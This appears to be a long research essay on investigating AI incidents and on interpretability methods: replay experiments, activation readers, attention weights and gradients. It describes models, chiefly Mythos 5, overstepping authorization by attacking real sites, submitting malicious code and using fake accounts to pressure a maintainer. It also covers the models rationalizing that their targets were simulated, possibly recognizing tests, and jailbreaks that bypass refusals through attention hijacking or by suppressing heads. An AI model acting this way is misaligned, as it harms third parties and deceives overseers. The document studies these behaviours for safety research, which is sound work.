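Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Recency could also produce this pattern, if the model simply gives more weight to the last thing it has read. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by filling the intervening turns with harmless work of the same length. The reminder should keep most of its effect if momentum is the cause, but the effect should still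 fade if the cause is recency.

Another problem is that the intervening turns appear to come from the original transcript, which had no reminder. The edited version therefore seems to show the model continuing for three turns after being told to stop. The model would rarely have done this on its own, since it stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was fresh. The 40 percent figure describes its behavior in that unusual situation. Forecasting how long a reminder lasts in practice would require inserting it and letting the model write all the later turns.

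### Authorization and Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real site with real users. An investigator who assumed that both models had the same problem might have learned very little by trying to convince Opus 4.7 that the site was real. Anthropic tried this by inserting a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, and it also tried two cues about permission.

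| Edit | Acted against the real site | Went beyond reading pages and data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note in the user's turn stating that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, so the first two rows may differ by only one replay. The banner's effect is too large to be chance. Whether Opus 4.7 went ahead therefore depended on signs that it lacked authorization, and very little on further signs that the company was real. The last two edits differ in both wording and position, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 23 percent to zero came from the firmer language rather than from the message coming from the user.

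The model's answers to questions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. The model said in 89 percent of answers that the company was real and in 75 percent that it had authorization. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. These questions may have created the doubt they were meant to detect. In replays without them, the model raised ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of its reasoning passages.

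### The UK replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models. It lists 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and found no resulting real-world harm. It was more cautious at this stage than Anthropic had been, writing that it could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

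The incident report lists several circumstances that could have contributed. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to complete within the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned actions. These explanations are hypotheses, and testing most of them would take another round of runs.

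Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used such experiments to test what the model believed. They summarized the transcript up to just before the model submitted its malicious code, then added information to the summary as if the model had learned it earlier. Each of the 16 possible edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. The model then either continued the task for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the tools, or answered direct questions.

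It took about four edits on average before Mythos 5 answered, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent). Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might be more likely to follow it.

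The placement of the evidence may explain why this result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original attack completely. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received and watched a few turns, whereas AISI put its facts into a long summary that also contained the attack plan, and gave the model up to 50 turns to act on it. Both results make sense if recent text influences the model much more than older text, as the scope reminders suggest. However, the incidents also differ, and neither group reports swapping the placements, which would test this explanation directly.

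Other models besides Mythos 5 showed the same gap between answers and behavior. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, in answer to a separate question, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. An answer to a direct question shows what a model can work out when prompted, but doesn't show that the model worked it out or used it during the task. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

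Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project had an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Every invalid argument also supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated.

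The second point is weaker than it looks, because a model that had simply learned to expect simulations would make the same one-sided errors without any motive. The investigators also knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have overlooked invalid arguments for that conclusion. A sharper test would reverse the incentive by setting a task that the model may continue only if the people involved are real. Errors from motivated reasoning should then favor "real", while errors from a fixed expectation should still favor "simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely motive is to complete the task, and they call their evidence about causes in training relatively indirect.

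Anthropic's separate study of the same incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), finds unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". One can accept that judgment about conduct without knowing what the model believed.

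Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models do better. In AISI's larger evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of samples, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better training. AISI does not rule out that the newer models merely recognize alignment tests. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 2 percent of samples, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Researchers could try to settle this by suppressing the recognition and rerunning the evaluation, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, with the same risk of side effects.

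Both organizations have also asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, for an outside review. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing the transcripts of its own incident. These reviews may be especially useful for judging what a model believed, since Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence on this meant.

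### Looking for the cause in training

The circumstances alone do not explain why Mythos 5 responded to them so badly. Anthropic searched the model's training for an answer and did not find a single root cause.

It began by measuring biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, which a model graded from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each had a median of 1, which is consistent with biased reasoning contributing to the attacks. But several older models had medians between 5 and 7, and Mythos 5 did far more harm than some of them in Anthropic's replication of the exercise. It took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for Opus 4.6, so the score doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse.

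Anthropic then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage and 2.0 percent late in it. If the rewards had encouraged this reasoning, the rate would probably have risen. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application wasn't real. Anthropic suggests that long experience of simulated environments may have taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This hypothesis is plausible and would explain the one-sided errors AISI found, but it is unconfirmed.

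The best evidence comes from a training experiment. Anthropic compared two models trained from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. One was the final Mythos 5, and the other was trained on more alignment environments, such as deliberately impossible tasks where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The median biased-reasoning score was 6 for the checkpoint, 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the alternative. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The comparison shows that such training can reduce biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. It can't show that the lack of such training caused the July incident, because training can reduce a behavior that has some other cause.

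### Reading activations

All of this evidence comes from the model's input or output text. An activation reader translates a model's activations into words or labels without changing the activations, so it might reveal beliefs that the model has not written down.

The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

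where $h$ is the activation, and the researcher fits the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples, say of text about real and simulated networks. A probe can detect only the property that somebody labeled, and it may have learned a correlate of that property, which takes separate controls to rule out. With an SAE, the investigator looks at which latents are active and reads descriptions of them, which someone (often another model) has written after studying the texts that activate each latent most.

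A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in whole paragraphs. One model writes the description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, so training favors descriptions that preserve information. The descriptions still sometimes contain made-up claims. Anthropic also used a simpler tool, the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a body of text.

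Anthropic applied the NLA and the T-lens to Mythos 5. At points where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the T-lens found words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions, against 8.2 percent in matched text. The reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, or 19 percent, the NLA's description signaled that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, the reasoning would mention a "simulated internet" while the NLA's description stated that the network was real.

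Anthropic does not report how often the NLA describes things as real when nobody has raised the question. That baseline would help interpret the 19 percent, because "real" is an ordinary word for a working website. Anthropic calls the two results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model had unexpressed doubts.

The NLA also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted a signal of this kind as stable if it appeared at some length in at least three of five descriptions of the same response. It found 103 stable cases (4 percent) among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Anthropic acknowledges a benign reading, in which these phrases may only describe what the model was writing. In those answers, the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably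 have continued afterward.

For the research model, Anthropic did look at a comparison group. It asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalization in ten of the 210, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those answers were only the other 15 in which the model said no, the comparison is weak evidence, because a signal that appears in ten of 210 answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

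### A test of activation readers

Even if the NLA's reading is correct and Mythos 5 did represent the network as real, it would still be unclear whether that representation, or some urge to rationalize, affected the attack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether activation readers help answer such causal questions. They used CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which automates the first experiments in an investigation.

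CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt in a set, and a model reads them and picks out unexpected behaviors. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how the behavior's frequency changes. An independent judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error when writing a function that returns a random number. The explanation was that the function's parameter names caused the error, so renaming them should prevent it.

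Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as ground truth rather than the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, is given a transcript, a behavior and one proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors can also make five queries to an activation reader, which is an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). In earlier exercises, all three tools had helped auditors find a hidden property that researchers had fine-tuned into a model.

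None of the three beat the agent that saw only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after the researchers tried to get the agents to use the tools better.

The agents used the tools, but the gains in some cases and the losses in others canceled out. In the random-number case, the NLA's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the parameter names were responsible. In other cases, the output missed what mattered or misled the agent. The more basic problem was that the outputs almost never described a causal link between the feature of the prompt and the behavior. They nearly always described both, but an agent could usually see both in the transcript already. The agent had to guess at the connection, sometimes from thousands of tokens in which nothing addressed the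 question.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their test doesn't show that activation readers are useless. Most of the behaviors they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation for a tool to find. They also used an average sample of cases, while an investigator can pursue the few outputs that are unusually specific or surprising. And the test covers only questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by running the edit. Investigators mostly use activation readers when they can't run such a check, often to find out what a model believed. A tool whose output mentions concealment when nobody had thought to look for it is useful even if it can't predict the result of an edit.

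Claims about a model's beliefs often imply a causal claim. For example, the statement that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. The July account of Mythos 5 was reassuring for the same reason, but it failed when Anthropic changed the evidence and the behavior stayed the same.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that investigators separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have found in the transcript alone. For the Mythos 5 readings, that would mean giving the same 2,430 answers to a reader without the NLA and counting how often that reader also wrote "building a justification". Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on activation readers as suggestive until those tools do better on tests like theirs. They would prefer to check such claims by changing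 the prompt or the activations, though they admit it is often hard to design an edit that changes only the suspected cause.

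## What attention weights show

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to look at. A head produces one for every token it can draw on, and software can display them as a heat map over the prompt. Suppose the model has written the phishing email, and at the last position before the reply one head placed 90 percent of its attention on the word "bank". The heat map doesn't establish that the mention of a bank caused the model to comply, because, like the output of an activation reader, it comes from a run in which nobody changed anything. It also leaves out most of what the head did.

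### The weight and what it multiplies

Recall that a head at position $t$ adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V h_{t'}.$$

The heat map shows only the weight $A_{t,t'}$, but the influence of token $t'$ through this head also depends on the transformed vector $W_O W_V h_{t'}$ (its value vector, for short) and on what later layers do with the sum.

Let $u$ be the direction that raises the logit of "Subject", which would open the email, relative to "I", which would open a refusal. Let $v_{t'} = u^\top W_O W_V h_{t'}$ be the push toward the email that token $t'$ would give with an attention weight of 1. The head's direct push is then $\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'} v_{t'}$. If "bank" has an attention weight of 0.9 and a $v$ of 0.1, it contributes 0.09. If "training" has an attention weight of only 0.1 but a $v$ of 3.0, it contributes 0.30, more than three times as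 much as "bank".

Suppose "bank" and "training" have identical value vectors. Because the weights sum to one, any split between the two words gives the same output, and a heat map that highlights "bank" is no more informative than one that highlights "training".

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text is long enough, many sets of attention weights give the same output, even if the value vectors differ, as they nearly always do. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. Keeping the head's output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes at most $d_v + 1$ independent constraints on them, where $d_v$ is the number of dimensions in the head. BERT, an early transformer used in much of this research, has 64-dimensional heads, so a 128-token text leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Prompts to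 current agents can run to many thousands of tokens, which leaves many more. The weights must also stay positive, which limits how much they can change when one token has nearly all the attention.

This means that part of the pattern in a heat map may have no effect on anything downstream, although the weights aren't arbitrary, since the model computed one particular set from its queries and keys. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part with no effect and call the remainder effective attention. When they do, a large peak of attention on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, disappears in BERT's middle layers.

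Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, reached a similar result by measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. BERT gives separators, periods and commas a lot of attention, but their value vectors tend to be short, so they contribute little. For separators, the correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69. Length is an incomplete measure because a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to refusing. Even $v$ covers only the direct effect on the logits, which a later layer could cancel.

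### The 2019 debate

Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain a model's output by studying simpler models. In these models, a recurrent network processed a text word by word, usually in both directions, and produced one vector (a hidden state) per word. An attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a classifier turned the average into a label such as "negative review".

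Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In their best-known example, a negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial weights highlight "was", but the model outputs 0.01 (almost certainly negative) with both. Random shuffling changed that output by a median of 0.006. For many other texts, though not all, very different weights also gave nearly the same prediction.

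The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace also compared attention with scores based on gradients and on deleting one word at a time. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient scores was about 0.37. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the recurrent network. Its state at "was" contained information from the rest of the review, including "waste", so moving attention from one word to the other may have changed very little. That resembles the case of identical value vectors, and it weakens the argument that the two heat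 maps give incompatible explanations.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set a classifier's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether its label changed. Their main model attended first to words and then to sentences, and they changed only the sentence weights. The label changed in only about 9 to 14 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. But removing the largest weight usually affected the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights were an informative but noisy guide to each sentence's influence on the output.

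One reason for the low figure is redundancy. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. The removal test then shows only that the top sentence was not necessary. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another, in ranked order, until the label changed. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, the label changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

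Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative attention weights. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens. For each review, the search could adjust about that many weights afresh to match a single number, so its success was unsurprising. No trained model had produced those weights, and it wasn't clear that one could. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be correct without being the only one.

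Their own tests had mixed results. They first trained models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets, these models did almost as well as models with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is a perfect score), so learned weights could explain little about the predictions there. They then trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. It succeeded, but its attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

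Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple model that processes each word without its neighbors, and measured how well it learned the task.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

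On three of the four tasks, the original weights helped the simple model much more than the adversarial weights did, so the original weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't establish whether the original model relied on those words, which is what an investigator wants to know.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found the adversarial model hard to interpret for another reason. It learns to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, and this may push it toward the same patterns in the data and so toward similar attention. They thought the underlying problem was that a classification task doesn't make a hidden state preserve information about its own word. When they added training objectives that encouraged this, the evidence for attention as a faithful explanation improved.

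### From small classifiers to many-layer models

We can't assume that the percentages from 2019 hold for current language models. Those experiments changed only the final attention layer of a small classifier, just before its last step. A modern model has many heads in each of dozens of layers, and altering the weights in an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in all later ones, so shuffling attention could do far more damage. Serrano and Smith warned that other forms of attention might behave differently.

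The concern about mixing still applies. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each activation in BERT. The token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the activation there after the first layer, and 10.7 percent after the last. After the last layer, some other token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. So when a head in a late layer attends to the position of "bank", the token "bank" may have contributed little to the vector it reads there.

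Each position still retains information about its original token, which a simple linear transformation could recover from 93 percent of BERT's final activations. These figures won't transfer exactly to chat models, because BERT's positions draw on text in both directions, while a chat model's draw only on earlier text. In a chat model, the positions at the start of a prompt therefore contain relatively little information from other tokens, while later positions can contain information from anything before them.

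### Attention weights have no sign

An attention weight is always positive, so it can't show whether a token made the model's output more or less likely. If the model complies with the phishing request while a head attends strongly to the word "phishing", that word may well have been the strongest reason to refuse. Deleting it would then make compliance even more likely, and presenting a heat map as the reason for complying would reverse the word's actual effect.

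Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this error. They take the input feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and compute how far the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$ falls:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If the score $w(x^*)$ is positive, removing the feature should lower confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. The test counts a violation when $w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0$. Removal can create strange inputs, so the test averages over three methods: deleting the feature, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

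The table shows the share of violations for plain attention and for three scores that combine attention with a gradient. The gradient estimates how the answer would change if the attention weight were slightly larger.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
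| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a score must show the direction of an influence. The two middle rows complicate this a little. The score that uses only the size of the gradient is never negative, so it can't show direction, yet it did slightly better than the score that keeps the sign. Presumably it selects a different top feature, which has more influence and supports the answer more often. Part of plain attention's failure therefore comes from selecting the wrong token, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

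Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector doesn't solve the problem, since a length is never negative either. This method was among the worst in the test. Violations were also more common in models with more layers. The test checks only the sign of the top-scoring feature, so a method could pass while badly misjudging how much each token mattered.

### Attention in explanations of jailbreaks

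Most recent work that uses attention to explain unsafe outputs concerns jailbreaks. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpretation methods for safety, describes attention weights as an early way to find the tokens behind an output, which later methods extended by adding the value vectors and other parts of the computation. Some studies also change the attention or the heads, and the results often support a different conclusion from the attention pattern that prompted the change.

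In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention the harmful part of a prompt receives with the jailbreak text around it, divided by how much it receives alone. For one automated attack on Google's Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. Similar declines occurred in three other models and with two other kinds of jailbreak.

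Attention weights sum to one, so any added text takes some attention away from the request. But the added text had the same length throughout the attack, so this can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The pattern looks real, but it is only a correlation. The attack searches for text that produces compliance, so any internal change that accompanies compliance would also appear.

Hu and colleagues then sharpened the attention weights, which concentrates them on fewer tokens, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. This doesn't establish that lost attention to the harmful request causes compliance, because they describe two ways in which sharpening could work. It could concentrate attention on the request, so that the model refuses, or on the jailbreak text, so that the model attends even less to the request and fails to produce a harmful answer to it. One could distinguish these by checking whether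 the sharpened runs that ended in refusal were also the ones in which attention to the request recovered.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, included the value vectors from the start. They studied attacks that append an unintelligible string to a harmful request, mostly on the small model Gemma2-2B. If $y_S$ is what the attention part of a layer draws from a group of tokens $S$, and $y$ is that part's total output at the last position before the reply, their dominance score is

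$$D_S = \frac{\langle y_S, y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all tokens sum to one, and a score can be negative. In the upper half of the layers, the attack strings had scores more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of added text, while the harmful request contributed very little. The score compares a token's contribution with the total output of the attention part, which is not specific to refusal, so a string could contribute the most without being the reason the model complied.

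Interventions gave stronger evidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the formatting tokens just before the reply from attending to the attack string. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed. When they also wrote an agreeable opening for the model's reply, the block still defeated more than 60 percent of the jailbreaks for most strings. They then copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks with the same harmful request, which made the failed attack succeed in most of 300 pairs. The route from the string to the formatting tokens was therefore necessary for these attacks and usually sufficient.

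It is less clear why blocking attention to the string made the attacks fail, because blocking also shifts the string's share of attention to the remaining tokens, including the harmful request. The model may have lost something the string supplied, or the request may have regained its influence. Removing the string's contribution without rescaling the other weights could separate these explanations.

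### Choosing heads by what they write

A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to whether the model needs that head. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 heads chosen for their attention to the safety instructions reversed at most one refusal per model, although shifting where heads attended had a much larger effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranks heads by how strongly their output points along a refusal direction, and finds that disabling a small number of them is enough to bypass refusals. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in other ways, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a head's output can matter more than where it attends.

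Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also scored heads by their output along a refusal direction. They compared refused harmful requests with successful jailbroken versions of the same requests. Roughly 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2. Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to refusal under attack. Others in the middle layers stayed active even when the model complied, which suggests that a jailbreak can succeed while the model still represents the request as harmful.

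When Yin and colleagues intervened on eight of the suppressed heads, the model's compliance with requests it normally refuses rose from zero to over 95 percent. Suppressing these heads is therefore sufficient for compliance. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also use other mechanisms, so the result doesn't show that any particular jailbreak worked by suppressing these heads. To test that, an investigator could restore the heads' normal outputs during a successful jailbreak and see whether the model refuses again.

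*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looks for important heads by copying their activations between runs with and without a jailbreak, instead of using a heat map of attention weights. This takes more computation than reading the weights, but it measures an effect on the output from the start.

### Claims that attention supports alone

Suppose that when the coding assistant begins its misleading report, one attention head attends strongly to the log line that records the failed test. The attention weight shows that the head could have drawn information from that position. It doesn't show that the information was about the failure, because the activation there also contains information from earlier text. It also doesn't show whether the information affected the report or, if it did, whether it made the assistant more likely to conceal the failure or to disclose it.

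A useful comparison is a matched run in which the assistant admits the failure. If the head attends to the log equally in both runs, its attention pattern can't explain the difference, although the information it takes from the log still might. If it attends to the log only when the assistant conceals the failure, the head is a more likely cause, but the evidence is still correlational.

A very small weight is somewhat more conclusive. It means that this head took little from that position, unless the value vector is unusually large. The same information could still have reached the report through another head, or through a position that picked it up in an earlier layer. Heat maps are therefore most useful for choosing which heads and positions to intervene on first. Ranking them by weight times value would probably waste fewer experiments than ranking them by weight alone.

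## What gradients and attribution scores show

Ranking heads by attention weight times value still leaves out what later layers do with a head's output. Gradients include those layers. Let $M$ be a score for the behavior, such as the logit of "Subject" minus the logit of "I" in the phishing example. The gradient of $M$ with respect to an activation $h$ is

$$\nabla_h M = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_d}\right).$$

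Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes when the corresponding entry of $h$ increases very slightly and the later layers recompute. A single backward pass, which works from the output toward the input, computes the gradients for all the model's activations.

Investigators usually care about a bigger change, such as taking the activation away or giving it the value it had in another run. An attribution score estimates the effect of that change by assuming that the gradient stays the same all the way:

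$$M(h) - M(h_0) \approx \nabla_h M \cdot (h - h_0).$$

Here $h_0$ is the baseline, the value that represents the activation's absence. If the baseline is zero, the score is called gradient times input, because researchers first used it on input features. If the baseline is the activation from a contrast run, the method is called attribution patching, and the score estimates how much $M$ would fall under a removal patch.

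A component can have a large gradient but an attribution score of zero. For example, increasing the activation of a latent for threats might make a threatening email much more likely, which gives the latent a large gradient. But if the latent is inactive both on this prompt and in the baseline, $h - h_0$ is zero along its direction, so its attribution score for the email the model wrote is zero.

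### Saturation

Suppose a component's activity is a single number $a$, and the probability that the coding assistant conceals a failed test is

$$y = \sigma(10a - 5), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the behavior run, $a = 1$, so $y$ is 0.993. The gradient is $10y(1-y)$, or about 0.07, and with a baseline of zero the attribution score is also about 0.07. But setting $a$ to 0 lowers $y$ to 0.007, a drop of 0.99, so the component accounts for almost all of the concealment. The attribution score underestimates this effect by over 90 percent because the curve is nearly flat at $a = 1$.

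Starting from the contrast run doesn't help, since the curve is just as flat at $a = 0$. In the middle of the curve, the estimate is too large instead of too small. At $a = 0.5$ the estimated drop is 1.25, which is impossible for a probability of 0.5, and the true drop is 0.49.

In this example, scoring the logit of $y$ instead of its probability would avoid the problem. The logit is $10a - 5$, which is linear in $a$, so the estimate would be exact. That is a good reason to prefer logits, but it only avoids saturation in the last step of the computation. Softmax also produces the attention weights inside every layer, and those can saturate too.

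### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a model $F$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example, the gradient rises from 0.07 to 2.5 halfway along the line and falls back to 0.07. Its integral is $y(1) - y(0)$, or 0.99, and averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points gives 0.987. With several features, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

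The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the investigator compares $a = 1$ with $a = 0.8$ instead of zero, the component's score drops from 0.99 to 0.04. Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes in activation. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a neutral baseline where the model's output is near zero, such as a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. A neutral activation in layer 20 of a chat model is harder to identify.

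Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the model's score for complying is the smaller of two signals, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures how authorized the request seems and $x_2$ how harmless. The score rises by 1 between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the prompt $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between them, where $x_1$ is always the smaller signal, so it credits $x_1$ with the whole rise. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ would credit everything to $x_2$. Another method averages over both orders and gives each signal half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

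In this case, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although setting $x_2$ to zero would eliminate compliance. A necessary component can therefore receive a score of zero. The investigator can avoid this by integrating over one component at a time while holding the other at its actual value. Each component then gets a score of 1, the true effect of removing it, but the scores add up to 2.

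Several sets of plausible axioms single out the straight-line version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on those assumptions. One of the original axioms, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same outputs on all inputs to get the same scores. Scores for input tokens therefore can't distinguish two models that produce the same outputs by different internal routes, and an investigator who wants to know the route has to compute scores for activations instead.

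### OpenAI's latent attribution study

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) applied attribution to unsafe model behavior. OpenAI researchers had previously looked for the responsible SAE latents by comparing a model before and after a problematic round of fine-tuning. They selected the latents whose activations differed most, then steered with each one to see whether the behavior changed. But the latents that change most in fine-tuning may not be the ones that cause the behavior, and the comparison requires two closely related models.

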